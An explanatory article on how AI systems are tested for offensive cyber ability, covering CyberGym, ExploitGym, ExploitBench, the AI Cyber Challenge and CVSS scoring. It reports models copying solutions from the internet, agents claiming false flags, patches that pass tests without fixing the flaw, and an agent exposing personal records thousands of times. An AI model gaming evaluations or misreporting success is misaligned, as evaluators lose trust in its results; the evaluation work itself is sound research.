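# AI systems that find software vulnerabilities and map attacks in simulated networks

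## What an AI security test is

An AI security test measures how well an AI system can attack computers. The testers give a language model hacking tools and a target that they own or have permission to attack, then record how far the model gets. The target may be a single program, a network of virtual machines or, more rarely, the working network of a real organisation. A model that finds weaknesses cheaply helps the people who repair them, but it would help criminals just as much, so governments as well as software companies want to measure this ability. The method and most of its vocabulary come from the older trade of penetration testing.

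### Attacking with permission

A penetration test is an attack on a system, with its owner's permission, to find weaknesses. NIST, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, described the practice in a 2008 technical guide that remains a standard reference. Assessors imitate real attackers, often with the same tools and on live systems, and mostly look for combinations of weaknesses that give more access together than any one would alone. *The Rise and Rise of LLM-powered PenTesting Systems* (Al-Sinani and Mitchell) traces the idea to the "tiger teams" that government and industry formed in the 1960s to probe their own machines.

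People also call this work ethical hacking because testers use an intruder's techniques with the owner's permission. In the UK, section 1 of the *Computer Misuse Act 1990* makes it an offence to cause a computer to perform any function with intent to gain access to programs or data, if the access is unauthorised and the person knows it. The owner's consent makes the access authorised, so a tester who has it does not commit that offence. *CHECK penetration testing*, from the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), describes a UK scheme under which NCSC-approved companies test public bodies and critical infrastructure.

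Owners can consent only to tests of systems they control, so the parties agree a scope in writing beforehand. The plan that NIST recommends lists the systems and addresses that testers may touch and those they may not, such as a payroll database that the organisation cannot do without for a day. If some of the systems are on another company's network, that company usually has to consent in writing too. Rules of engagement specify which tools the testers may use and at what hours. Testers who skip this preparation risk "legal troubles", according to the Penetration Testing Execution Standard's *Pre-engagement Interactions*. Even a careful test can damage a live system, which is a good reason to try an unpredictable AI agent on an isolated copy first.

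Testers divide the work into slightly different stages, but the order hardly varies. They first survey the target, collecting public records, address ranges and anything else that shows what the organisation runs. Then they scan it to find which machines respond and which services and versions they run, and compare the results with databases of known weaknesses. Next they try to use one of those weaknesses to gain a foothold, the first machine or account they control. From there they raise their privileges on that machine and move to other machines and accounts in the same network (lateral movement). Finally, they write a report that describes each weakness, rates the risk and recommends repairs.

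In practice, testers go back and forth between discovery and attack. NIST draws an arrow from the attack phase back to discovery because a foothold often reveals machines and information that nobody could see from outside, and the tester then surveys the network again from the new position. Exploiting a weakness also confirms that it exists, whereas a scanner only reports that it may.

### Vulnerabilities, exploits and practice grounds

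A vulnerability is a flaw in software or configuration that lets someone do what the system's owner did not allow. CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates reports of such flaws, lists configuration choices and unexpected interactions between systems among the causes in its definition, *Vulnerability*, so a vulnerability need not be a programmer's mistake. An exploit is an input or series of actions that uses a vulnerability to do something the owner did not allow. For example, if a website passes whatever a visitor types into a search box straight to its database, the missing check is the vulnerability, and text that makes the database return other people's records is the exploit. A proof of concept is a minimal demonstration that the vulnerability is real, often an input that only crashes the program.

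AI agents often identify a vulnerability but fail to exploit it. In *Hackers or Hallucinators?*, Peng, Li and colleagues (2026) ran 13 open-source attack agents on a common set of challenges. In about 57% of the runs they examined on challenges that depended on a publicly catalogued vulnerability, the agent matched the target to the right catalogue entry but failed to build a working exploit.

A zero-day is a vulnerability that the software's maintainers do not yet know about, so they have had no chance to repair it. An AI model's training data may include a description of a catalogued vulnerability, possibly with a finished exploit, but the model has no such help with a zero-day.

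Most tests use either capture-the-flag tasks or cyber ranges. A capture-the-flag task is a self-contained hacking exercise, solved by finding a hidden string called the flag. It is quick to run, and a script can mark it. A cyber range is an isolated network of virtual machines for practising or testing attacks and defence. It takes more work to build, but it allows lateral movement, where an attacker moves from one machine to another, which a single-machine exercise leaves out.

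### Simulation and emulation

A simulation is a program that stores a description of a network and computes the outcome of each move the agent chooses, without carrying out any attack. An emulation runs real software on isolated virtual machines, so an attack succeeds only if it works on that software.

*NASimEmu* (Janisch, Pevný and Lisý, 2023) provides both a simulator and an emulator for the same kind of network, which makes the two easy to compare. The simulator stores each machine as a row of numbers that record its address, operating system and services, and whether the agent has discovered or compromised it. The agent can take seven actions, including scanning, running an exploit and choosing to stop. In the simulator, an exploit succeeds if the target machine has the matching service. The emulator instead translates the same action into an instruction for Metasploit, a widely used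 attack toolkit, which tries the exploit on a virtual machine with a real operating system. The program then reconstructs the result from the logs.

Janisch and colleagues acknowledge that the simulator's rule doesn't hold for many real machines, because someone may have patched the service or configured it differently. Their simulation also leaves out stolen passwords, and its firewalls either allow all traffic between two parts of the network or block all of it. An agent can learn to exploit simplifications like these and then fail on real systems, a problem researchers call the reality gap. Janisch and colleagues trained an agent in the simulator and ran it successfully in the emulator. But the emulator offered only five exploitable services, so the result supports the abstraction for a small set of moves and is weak evidence about a company's network.

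Simulation is still used because it takes less computing power than emulation. Agents that learn by trial and error need enormous numbers of attempts, and Janisch and colleagues ran 256 simulated networks in parallel. *Network Environment Design for Autonomous Cyberdefense* (2021), which describes a training system that supports both simulation and emulation, states that emulating *m* parallel copies of a network of *n* machines takes *n* × *m* containers (lightweight isolated environments, each standing in for one machine). Emulating 256 copies of a 20-machine network would therefore take 5,120 containers. A language model already has most of its knowledge before the test and may need only a few runs, so emulation is practical for testing it.

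The word "simulated" can be confusing because writers use it for both simulations and emulations. For example, *The Last Ones*, a well-known test discussed below, is called a "simulated corporate network attack" in the literature. The company is fictional, but the test runs on virtual machines, so it is an emulation in the sense above.

### One run from start to finish

*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) reuses data from The Last Ones and describes a run. The agent's goal is to steal sensitive data from a protected internal database. This takes 32 steps, in which the agent has to survey the network, steal credentials, move between machines and reverse-engineer some software.

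The designers of a test must choose the agent's starting access as well as its goal. NIST distinguishes an outsider, who gets little more than the target's addresses, from an insider, who starts behind the firewall with something like an ordinary employee's account. A test that starts the agent as an insider can show how far an intruder would spread, but not whether the intruder would have got in. The agent also needs tools. In The Last Ones, it has Kali Linux, an operating system that comes with a large collection of security software.

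A language model by itself only produces text. The software around it, called the scaffold, gives it tools, memory and a loop in which to act. At each turn, the scaffold sends the model the goal and a record of everything so far. The model writes some brief reasoning and calls a tool, for example to scan part of the network. The scaffold runs the tool, adds the output to the record and sends the longer record back. If the scan fails, the error message also goes into the record, and the model can try something else. Researchers call this pattern ReAct, short for reasoning and acting. An attack lasting many hours repeats the same cycle.

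The token budget usually limits the attack. It is the maximum amount of text that the model may read and write in one run, measured in tokens, the fragments in which a model processes text. A token is on average somewhat shorter than an English word. The Last Ones allows up to 100 million tokens. The model rereads the record at every turn, so the total grows roughly with the square of the number of turns. If each turn adds 1,000 tokens, the record after 400 turns holds 400,000 tokens, and the model has by then read about 80 million. Scaffolds therefore compact the record by replacing older parts with a summary. A summary can omit details the model needs later, such as a password, and Peng and colleagues found that memory management was a key factor in how well the agents did. A larger budget can also change the same model's result, so a score is hard to interpret without the budget.

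A run ends when the agent reaches the goal, runs out of budget or decides that it has finished. The agent's own decision is the least reliable of these. Of the 13 agents that Peng and colleagues tested, 8 reported a false flag on at least one challenge, typically after mistaking a similar-looking string for the real flag, and such an error can end a run early. Using stronger models in the same scaffolds did not eliminate the problem. Janisch and colleagues chose not to have their simulator stop the agent once it has found everything, because a real intruder does not know how many valuable machines there are. In principle they let the agent decide when to stop, but in their experiments they cut each attempt off after 20 steps.

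A capture-the-flag task is scored pass or fail, depending on whether the agent submitted the right string. The emulator in *NASimEmu* similarly keeps a unique string in a file that only a privileged user can read, so possession of the string is evidence of privileged access. Pass-or-fail scoring is too coarse for a long attack, because an agent that fails at the last step would score the same as one that never started. The Last Ones groups its 32 steps into nine milestones and gives credit for each milestone reached.

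Evaluators cannot tell from a correct flag alone how the agent got it. CAISI, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, searched its records of agents working on Cybench, a set of 40 capture-the-flag tasks. It found three cases where OpenAI's GPT-5 had taken the solution from the internet and one where o3 had. CAISI recommends that evaluators read the transcripts for cheating, close loopholes in the tasks and state the rules clearly in the prompt.

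An agent can succeed on a target in one run and fail on the same target in the next, so testers make five independent runs of The Last Ones.

### From adviser to attacker

Before language models, researchers planned automated attacks with tools such as attack graphs, which map all known attack paths. Al-Sinani and Mitchell note that these methods usually needed detailed knowledge of the target in advance and adapted badly to surprises. Researchers first used language models to advise human testers. PentestGPT (2023) kept a tree of finished and open tasks and guided a tester through it. It came 24th of 248 teams in a capture-the-flag competition, according to netidee's *How We Got Here?* (2026), a short history by the penetration tester and researcher Andreas Happe. Also in 2023, Happe and his colleagues built wintermute, a prototype that let GPT-3.5 issue commands to a Linux virtual machine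 without a human. It sometimes gained full control of the machine, but it often kept trying one idea long after most human testers would have dropped it. A successor used GPT-4-Turbo and had the model periodically summarise the state of the attack. It nearly matched a professional's success rate on the group's own benchmark of single Linux machines. Later systems such as Cochise and Incalmo moved from single machines to company networks.

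An attacking agent may not need a specialised scaffold. Peng and colleagues gave two general-purpose coding agents, Kimi CLI and Claude Code, little more than a simple prompt. The agents scored 72 and 69, higher than most of the 13 systems built for the purpose. One specialised system, LuaN1aoAgent, scored 83, so design evidently still makes some difference. But its score rose to 90 when the researchers removed its knowledge base, which suggests that some of the added components hinder the model.

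### Reading a result

AI security tests have no settled rules. CAISI's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which introduces a draft guide that was open for comment until March 2026, describes consistent practices as "only beginning to emerge". Two agents that have both "compromised a network" may have done very different things, and it takes four questions to find out what each one did.

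Security tests differ in what the attacker is given. The attacker has the source code and design plans in a white-box test, only what is visible from outside the system in a black-box test, and something in between in a grey-box test. For an AI agent, what it is given also includes its tools, any hints and its token budget.

Some tests use planted flaws, which are weaknesses that the designers put there on purpose. These make scoring easy because the designers already know the answers. They also guarantee that a way in exists, so an agent is right to keep trying, whereas on a real network it may be wasting its time.

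Security tests differ in whether they include an active defender, a person or system that notices an attack while it runs and responds to it. *NASimEmu* has none, so its agents can scan noisily with no risk of discovery. Radack's *Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment* (2008) describes how penetration testers address this with covert tests, which senior management approves without the IT staff's knowledge. Covert tests cost more because stealth takes time, but they give a better picture of an organisation's everyday security.

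A reported success may mean a crash, a captured flag, five out of nine milestones or full control of every machine, and the agent may have achieved it once or in every run. Happe points out in a netidee post that an agent that succeeds one time in ten is of little use to a professional tester, who needs dependable results. The same agent might be good enough for an intruder who can make ten attempts with nobody watching.

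## Finding flaws in code: CyberGym, ExploitGym and the AI Cyber Challenge

The simplest target for an AI security test is a single program whose source code the agent can read, with no network to cross and no defender. The agent has to find a place where the code mishandles its input, then produce an input that triggers the flaw. Developers automated parts of this work long before language models, mainly through static analysis and fuzzing, and agents now use both.

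Static analysis automatically checks source code, without running it, for patterns that are often dangerous. Fuzzing automatically feeds a program huge numbers of random or slightly altered inputs to see whether any of them makes it crash. Static analysis can cover a whole codebase, but it only identifies possible flaws, and somebody has to check each one. Fuzzing produces better evidence because every finding comes with the input that caused the crash. However, random changes seldom produce an input that a program with strict input requirements will accept, such as a well-formed PDF containing a particular kind of form.

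### How an agent searches code

A language model can read code and work out which input would reach a suspicious line, much as a human researcher does. *CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) describes a run in which GPT-4.1 worked on an image-processing program. The agent started with a short description of the flaw, which named a function and said that triggering the flaw required an image file with one section that was too short. It searched the source for the function, read how the program handles that section and found a valid sample image among the project's test files. The tool it needed to inspect the file's bytes was missing, so it installed one. It then created an image with a shortened section and ran the program on it, but the program did not crash. The agent added a single byte and ran the program again, and this time it crashed.

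In this case the description supplied the hypothesis. An agent that has only the code must form its own, for instance that the program relies on a length written in the file without checking it, and a wrong guess can use up many turns. Agents can also compile the program and write scripts that generate more complicated inputs. Wang, Shi and colleagues saw agents fail because they pursued unproductive ideas until they ran out of turns, declared success too early, or printed files too large for the model's context, the text it can take in at once.

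These tests rely on sanitizers, which are checks that a compiler can build into a program. A program that reads a few bytes past the end of a buffer (a block of memory set aside for data) may otherwise keep running normally, but a sanitizer stops it immediately and reports what went wrong and where.

### CyberGym

CyberGym, from the University of California, Berkeley, consists of 1,507 vulnerabilities in 188 open-source projects, including the video software FFmpeg and the encryption library OpenSSL. The vulnerabilities all come from OSS-Fuzz, a Google service that continuously fuzzes open-source software and keeps the inputs that cause crashes. The researchers located the change that fixed each vulnerability, so every task has versions of the program from just before and just after the fix. The median project has 387,491 lines of code in 1,117 files, and the median fix alters seven lines.

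The researchers can give the agent four levels of information. At level 0, the agent has only the unfixed code and may look for any flaw. Level 1, the standard setting, adds a text description of the vulnerability, typically about 24 words long. At level 2, the agent also sees the stack trace of the original crash, a list of the functions that were running when the program failed. Level 3 adds the fix and the repaired code, so the agent works like an attacker who studies a new update to attack machines that do not have it yet.

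An input passes if it crashes the program before the fix but not after it. The second condition ties the crash to the vulnerability that was fixed, because an input that triggered another flaw would normally crash both versions. A script can apply this rule thousands of times without anyone having to grade a written explanation. But the rule works only for flaws that sanitizers detect, which in CyberGym means memory errors in programs written mostly in C and C++. The test therefore doesn't cover weak cryptography, faulty logic or most of what can go wrong in a running web application.

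In the 2025 tests, Claude Sonnet 4 solved 17.9% of the tasks at level 1, the best result without extended reasoning. On a subset of 300 tasks, GPT-5 solved 22.0% with high reasoning effort and 7.7% with minimal effort. GPT-4.1 solved about 9% at level 1 and 3.5% at level 0. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 struggled with long inputs, succeeding only about one time in ten on the roughly two-thirds of tasks where the known crashing input was longer than 100 bytes.

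By June 2026, the best scores were about four times as high. OpenAI reported 81.8% for GPT-5.5 and 85.6% for GPT-5.5-Cyber, which it offers only to vetted defenders, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says new GPT-5.5-Cyber outperforms Anthropic's Mythos on cybersecurity benchmark*. The same article lists 83.8% for Anthropic's Mythos 5. The companies may have used better scaffolds or larger budgets than the Berkeley researchers, who allowed 100 turns per task. Those differences are unlikely to explain most of the rise, because the eleven models in the main 2025 comparison together solved only 27.2% of the tasks.

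The 2025 runs also found vulnerabilities that nobody had reported. In 759 cases, an agent missed the flaw it was supposed to reproduce but produced an input that crashed even the fixed version of the program. Of those inputs, 35 still crashed the newest version. After removing duplicates by hand, the researchers had nine zero-days, which had been in the code for at least 969 days on average. Other crashes showed that 18 official fixes were incomplete.

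Wang, Shi and colleagues then ran GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 at level 0 on the latest versions of 431 projects. GPT-5 caused 56 crashes, which revealed 22 distinct zero-days. GPT-4.1 found seven, including four that GPT-5 also found, bringing the study's total to 34. According to The Decoder's *Reasoning models like Claude Sonnet 4.5 are getting better*, Anthropic cited CyberGym results in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 found new vulnerabilities about 5% of the time, compared with 2% for the older Sonnet 4. In the same results, Sonnet 4.5 found them in more than a third of projects when allowed repeated attempts.

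### From a crash to control

The Center for AI Safety, a US non-profit, considers the previous generation of cyber benchmarks saturated, meaning the best models score too close to the top for the tests to tell them apart. Newer tests start where CyberGym ends. They give an agent an input that already triggers a flaw and measure whether it can turn that input into an exploit that takes control of the program.

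Taking control of a program is harder than crashing it, because the program has to go wrong in a particular way. If a flaw lets an attacker write a few bytes past the end of a buffer, almost any bytes might crash the program. To run their own code, attackers have to know what the program stores next to that buffer and change it so that the program keeps running and gives them a further ability, such as reading memory at an address they choose. Researchers call such an ability a primitive, and an exploit usually needs several in sequence. Defences aim to break this sequence. Address randomisation moves code and data to unpredictable places each time the program starts, so the attacker may first have to discover an address. A sandbox confines the damage to one region of memory or one restricted process.

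*ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) tested this step on 898 real vulnerabilities: 520 in ordinary programs, 185 in V8 (the engine that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser) and 193 in the Linux kernel (the core of the operating system). The agent gets the source code, a description of the flaw and an input that triggers it, and has two hours to run unauthorised code on a separate target.

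The target holds a newly generated flag that the agent can read only by taking control. A correct flag does not show how the agent got it, so a second AI agent reads the record of the run and judges whether the exploit used the supplied vulnerability. To check this judging, two of the researchers labelled 58 runs by hand. A judge built on GPT-5.5 agreed with them on all 58, and one built on Claude Opus 4.6 agreed on 56.

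The table gives results for one attempt per task with standard defences switched off. The researchers then switched the defences on and repeated the tasks where the agents had produced a successful exploit. The last column shows how many of those tasks the agents solved again.

| Model | Flags captured | Exploits of the supplied flaw | With defences on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 226 | 157 | 45 |
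| GPT-5.5 | 210 | 120 | 21 |
| GPT-5.4 | 65 | 54 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 36 | 15 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 12 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9 | 7 | 0 |
| GLM-5.1 | 11 | 4 | 0 |

In 90 runs, GPT-5.5 took control through a flaw other than the one it was given. Agents that did this had usually noticed a more useful flaw nearby, but sometimes they decided the supplied one was useless and searched the program for another. The researchers do not count these runs as successes because they want to compare models on the same flaws. But the result is equally bad for the program's owner, so the flag count, which includes these runs, is arguably the better measure of danger.

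Nobody knows how many of the 898 flaws can be exploited, so 157 successes do not amount to a 17% success rate on exploitable flaws. Claude Opus 4.6 made almost no progress after the first 30 minutes, while Mythos Preview was still adding successes well past two hours in a longer test. The comparison between companies is also slightly uneven, because Anthropic ran the Mythos Preview experiments and gave that model additional instructions. According to The Decoder, OpenAI has since reported ExploitGym scores of 39.5% for GPT-5.5-Cyber and 25.95% for GPT-5.5. GPT-5.5 scored 13.4% in the original study, so the set-up has evidently changed.

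The companies had switched off their safety filters for these experiments. With OpenAI's default filters on, GPT-5.5 produced no exploits, and in 88.2% of cases the filters stopped it before it used any tools.

ExploitGym gives no credit for partial progress, whereas *ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) divides exploitation into 16 capabilities on five tiers. The benchmark has 41 vulnerabilities in the JavaScript engine V8, which runs with its normal defences on. The agent receives the fix for each vulnerability, which shows where the flaw was. It begins by reaching the faulty code and triggering the flaw. It then has to build primitives inside V8's sandbox, extend them to the rest of the program's memory and finally take control.

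A program checks each capability. To verify that an agent can read memory, for example, the program puts a random number at an address and tests whether the agent's code returns it. Lee and Brumley avoid AI judges, which they argue introduce errors and biases. They also limit each run to 300 turns because a time limit, such as ExploitGym's two hours, penalises models whose provider responds slowly.

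All eight publicly available models tested in ExploitBench could routinely reach the faulty code and cause a crash. Of these, only GPT-5.5 escaped the sandbox. It did so on one vulnerability, and needed OpenAI's own scaffold to run arbitrary code on it. Mythos Preview, which was not public, ran arbitrary code on 18 of the 41 vulnerabilities. In ExploitGym, Mythos Preview exploited only 17 of 185 V8 flaws with defences on. ExploitBench supplies the fix, which probably explains some of the difference, and the choice of flaws may also contribute. The public leaderboard that Anthropic reproduces also counts the best of three trials, whereas ExploitGym allows one.

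The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and CAISI used ExploitBench in July 2026 to assess Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Moonshot planned to release the model's weights, the learned numbers that make it up, so that anyone could download and run it. CAISI (2026) reports that Kimi K3 scored 32%, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2, which had been the open-weight model with the strongest cyber abilities. The leading US models averaged 76.2%, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

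Kimi K3 achieved arbitrary code execution on none of the 41 vulnerabilities, while the leading models averaged 20. If its 32% score is the average share of the 16 capabilities it achieved, that corresponds to about five, the number in the two lowest tiers. That would mean Kimi K3 could typically trigger a flaw but do little with it. The institutes call their assessment preliminary. They found that the model's safeguards did not prevent it from attempting exploits, so its limited ability was the main obstacle.

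### The AI Cyber Challenge

The AI Cyber Challenge was a two-year competition for systems that find and fix vulnerabilities without human help. Its organiser, the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), rewarded fixing flaws more than finding them. Seven of 42 teams reached the final in August 2025. According to *SoK*, a study of the final (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026), the organisers put 63 flaws into real open-source projects such as the network analyser Wireshark. Thirty were in recent code changes that the systems received for inspection, and the other 33 could be anywhere in a project. Each team had $85,000 for computing and $50,000 for language models, and the systems ran unattended for about 143 hours.

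A proof of concept earned up to two points and a patch up to six. A patch had to remove the vulnerability without breaking the program, and the organisers tested it against every team's proofs of concept. Slow answers earned less, and a high share of wrong answers reduced a team's score. The security company Theori finished third, behind its competitor Trail of Bits, although it had more points before the penalty for wrong answers.

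Together the systems found 54 of the 63 planted flaws (86%) and patched 43 (68%), according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). Teams submitted patches in 45 minutes on average. In the semifinal a year earlier, teams found 22 planted flaws (37%) and patched 15 (25%), according to DARPA (2024). The totals for both rounds combine all the teams' results, and even the best single system may have scored well below them.

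DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* defines the cost per task, about $152, as the cost of one success, which could be a proof of concept, a patch, a correct verdict on a static-analysis alarm or a report linking several of these. The teams spent $359,000 in all, or about $6,600 for each of the 54 planted flaws they found. That money also paid for the patches, and several teams often found the same flaw, so a single reliable system would probably spend less per flaw.

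Afterwards, Zhang and colleagues ran ordinary fuzzing on the same programs to see what AI had added. Fuzzing alone found 34 of the 63 flaws. It found 30 of the 40 in C code but only 4 of the 23 in Java, where inputs had to satisfy more complicated rules. The finalists found 22 flaws that fuzzing missed, and 15 of those were in recent code changes. Language models thus helped most when the system had a rough location to search, or when the input had to meet conditions that random mutations rarely satisfy.

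Judging static-analysis alarms was harder. The organisers sent out 13, of which 8 were genuine. Two teams that relied mainly on a language model's judgement got 10 and 9 right, barely more than the 8 they would have got by calling every alarm genuine.

Patches can also pass every automated test and still be wrong. Zhang and colleagues gave Claude Code the planted flaws with their proofs of concept. Two experts then read the 53 patches that passed the tests and rejected 20. Some patches stopped an endless loop by capping the number of repetitions without fixing its cause. Another prevented a crash in an image library but produced the wrong colours at the edges. Even among the more accurate finalists, 16–21% of patches had faults of this kind.

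Team Atlanta won the final with 392.8 points against 219.4 for Trail of Bits. Zhang and colleagues attribute most of the gaps between teams to breakdowns, so the ranking is only a partial measure of skill at finding flaws. Two leading systems probably ran out of disk space on Wireshark, which took up about a terabyte once compiled for testing. An AI agent that searches large projects for days needs conventional engineering, which short benchmark tasks hardly test.

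The systems also found flaws that the organisers had not planted. DARPA counted 18, with patches for 11 of them, and Zhang and colleagues later counted 25, with patches for 12.

### Could models remember published bugs?

All the vulnerabilities in CyberGym are public, so a model might solve a task partly from memory and do worse on code that nobody has examined. Researchers call this problem contamination.

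To check whether exposure during training had raised scores, Wang, Shi and colleagues compared four models' results on vulnerabilities published before and after each model's training cut-off, the date at which its training data ends. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 11.9% of the earlier tasks and 12.5% of the later ones, while GPT-5 with minimal reasoning solved 7.7% and 8.0%. GPT-4.1 fell from 9.7% to 5.6%, but the difference was not statistically significant.

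This evidence is reassuring but weak, because GPT-4.1's later group contained only 142 tasks and it solved eight of them, so the test could easily have missed a real effect. The newest vulnerability in CyberGym dates from April 2025, so models with a later cut-off have no later group to compare. Memory might therefore explain more of the scores above 80% than it did of the 2025 scores. *CyberGym-E2E* (2026), a follow-up, builds its tasks directly from OSS-Fuzz, which lets researchers add newer vulnerabilities as they appear.

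Contamination matters less in exploitation tests, because the agent is given the flaw and has to work out how to exploit it. Many ExploitGym tasks also have no complete public exploit that a model could have memorised. Wang, Schiller and colleagues describe a V8 flaw that Google's fuzzers reported in October 2025, after GPT-5.4's training cut-off. GPT-5.4 produced a working exploit for it with defences off but failed with them on.

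The organisers of the AI Cyber Challenge planted most of its flaws, which models could not have read about in published reports. Ristea and Mavroudis (2024) had taken the same approach with the Nginx web server, where OpenAI's o1-preview succeeded on 92.85% of the planted flaws. But the challenge's organisers modelled many of their flaws on historical ones, so knowledge of the originals may still have helped. Planted flaws can also look artificial. A few in the final were backdoors labelled with the word "flag", and a system could repair them by deleting the suspicious code.

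Zero-days in real software are the best evidence that agents do more than recall known flaws, because no earlier report exists and nobody designed the flaw for a test. They can't provide a success rate, since nobody knows how many flaws the agent missed. They also need careful description, because sources can differ on what was found. OpenAI announced in November 2026 that its GPT-6 Cyber model had found at least 81 new vulnerabilities in the Firefox browser, and gave a figure of 948 for the Linux kernel, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* (2026). One news report that The Vanguard USA cites describes the 948 as vulnerabilities for which the model developed exploits, and another describes them as potential issues for which it prepared patches.

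## Explaining an exploit and checking the explanation

An AI agent that reads code or probes a website starts with a suspicion, for example that a page does not check who is requesting it. The website's owner needs more than a suspicion before repairing anything. A useful finding describes the flaw and its location, the conditions an attacker needs, why the attack works, the evidence, the severity and how to repair the flaw. Penetration testers already write reports like this, and some AI tests require them too. In *Measuring Safety in Autonomous Penetration Testing*, Ho ran a small student pilot in which four models attacked two simulated targets, a business website and a water-treatment plant. For each confirmed flaw, the agents had to report the exact command or request, part of the output, the affected service, the impact and a repair.

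### From suspicion to finding

In a hypothetical online shop, the web address of a customer's invoice ends in the invoice number, say 1042. If the customer changes the number to 1043, the page displays somebody else's invoice, with that person's name, address and purchases.

The flaw is a missing permission check in the code that fetches invoices. The report should locate it exactly, because "missing access control" could describe dozens of pages in the same shop. It should name the page, the part of the URL the attacker changes and the software version the agent tested.

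To exploit the flaw, an attacker only has to reach the site over the internet and guess an invoice number, which is easy because the shop numbers its invoices in order. The attacker does not need an account. An agent that was logged in as a customer when it found the flaw could easily conclude that an account is required, so it has to log out and repeat the request to learn whether the login matters.

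The attack works because the server sends back whichever invoice is requested by number, without checking that the person asking owns it. If this explanation is correct, a tester should be able to read other invoices by changing the number, whichever account they are logged in to.

The evidence is the request, the page the site returned and proof that the invoice belongs to another customer. A careful tester can avoid exposing a real person's data by creating a test customer, placing an order in that customer's name, logging out and opening the invoice. Agents are not always so careful. On Ho's business website, GPT-5.1 Codex Mini found 8 of the 11 known flaws, but its requests exposed personal records 21,619 times, counting repeats. The records were fictional, but the same test on a real site would have been a serious privacy problem.

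To fix the flaw, the shop's developers should make the server check that the logged-in customer owns the invoice, and refuse the request otherwise. Replacing the invoice numbers with long random ones would stop people from guessing them, but anyone with the link could still open the invoice.

### Scoring the severity

Severity ratings help owners decide what to repair first. The most familiar is the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which belongs to FIRST, a US non-profit that supports incident-response teams. In version 3.1, an analyst makes eight choices about the flaw, and a formula turns them into a base score from 0 to 10. For the invoice page, the choices are:

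| Metric | Value for the invoice page | Number in the formula |
|---|---|---|
| Attack vector | Network | 0.85 |
| Attack complexity | Low | 0.77 |
| Privileges required | None | 0.85 |
| User interaction | None | 0.85 |
| Scope | Unchanged | none (selects the version of the formula) |
| Confidentiality | High | 0.56 |
| Integrity | None | 0 |
| Availability | None | 0 |

"Scope unchanged" means that the harm stays within the system that contains the flaw. Integrity and availability are zero because the attacker can read invoices but cannot alter them or take the shop offline. The calculation has four steps:

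- Combined loss = 1 − (1 − 0.56) × (1 − 0) × (1 − 0) = 0.56
- Impact = 6.42 × 0.56 = 3.595
- Exploitability = 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85 = 3.887
- Base score = 3.595 + 3.887 = 7.482, which becomes 7.5

The last step rounds the score up to one decimal place, following the rule in the US National Vulnerability Database's *CVSS v3.1 Equations*. FIRST rates scores from 7.0 to 8.9 as high. If the attacker needed an ordinary customer account, the number for privileges would fall from 0.85 to 0.62 and the score to 6.5, which is medium. The agent's check after logging out therefore affects how soon the shop is likely to repair the flaw.

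A real flaw of almost the same kind scored much lower, at 5.3. Wordfence's *PeproDev Ultimate Invoice* (2025) describes a plugin for WordPress, the website software, that let visitors without an account view invoices for completed orders. The flaw's catalogue entry, *CVE-2024-13719*, differs from the invoice example only in that the loss of confidentiality is rated low instead of high. Under FIRST's definitions, "low" means the amount or kind of information lost is limited, and "high" means total disclosure or a direct, serious impact. Analysts could reasonably disagree about which definition fits a shop's invoices, and the choice changes the score by 2.2 points.

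Analysts sometimes rate the same vulnerability differently. NVD's *CVSS v3.1 Statistics for Patchstack as of 01/23/2026* (2026) compares NIST's ratings with those of Patchstack, a security company, and reports 77.5% agreement. For one vulnerability, Patchstack rated the loss of confidentiality as none, while NIST rated it as high because the description listed nothing that would limit the loss. A vulnerability can therefore score higher when its report is vague.

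CVSS also does little to measure whether a flaw exists. FIRST tells analysts to assume that the attacker has already found the flaw. Version 3.1 has an optional multiplier for confidence in the report, but its effect is small. If nobody knew the cause of the invoice problem and reports of it conflicted, the multiplier would be 0.92 and the score would fall only from 7.5 to 6.9.

Version 4.0, released in November 2023, removed this multiplier, according to *CVSS V4.0* by INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute. The new version also replaced scope with separate ratings for harm to the vulnerable system and harm to other systems, as *Common Vulnerability Scoring System Version 4.0* sets out. A new metric, attack requirements, covers some of what analysts used to count as attack complexity. New labels show what a score includes. CVSS-B is the base score alone, while CVSS-BTE also accounts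 for current threats and the owner's environment.

### Why a fluent explanation is weak evidence

A language model can write a complete report about a flaw that does not exist. Suppose an agent sees the number in the shop's web address and reports the flaw without trying a different number. If the shop does check who is asking, the report is false, but it could be word for word the same as a true one. Models are trained on many vulnerability reports, so a confident tone and correct terminology are almost no evidence that the agent tested its claim.

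Researchers count different things, such as false flags or misjudged static-analysis alarms, so their error rates are hard to compare. In Ho's pilot, all the runs together found 28 of 84 known flaws. Gemini Flash Lite and Qwen3 reported many findings, but Gemini Flash Lite's matched only one of the 21 flaws on the two targets, and Qwen3's matched only two. Ho warns against reading the rest as false alarms, because the scoring software sometimes split one finding into several. The test of ARTEMIS on a live university network, discussed below, also measured what share of an agent's reports were valid.

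An agent can also find a real flaw and get the cause wrong. In the invoice example, it might claim that the login system confuses one customer with another. A screenshot of invoice 1043 fits that claim, but a developer who acted on it would repair the login system and leave the flaw in place. Opening the invoice while logged out would expose the mistake.

Claude Code's patches for the AI Cyber Challenge flaws are indirect evidence that such mistakes are common, because experts rejected many that had passed every automated test. A bad patch does not prove that the model misunderstood the flaw, since it may have known the cause and chosen an easy way to pass the tests. But the rejections show that a working proof of concept and a passed test do not establish that the explanation is right.

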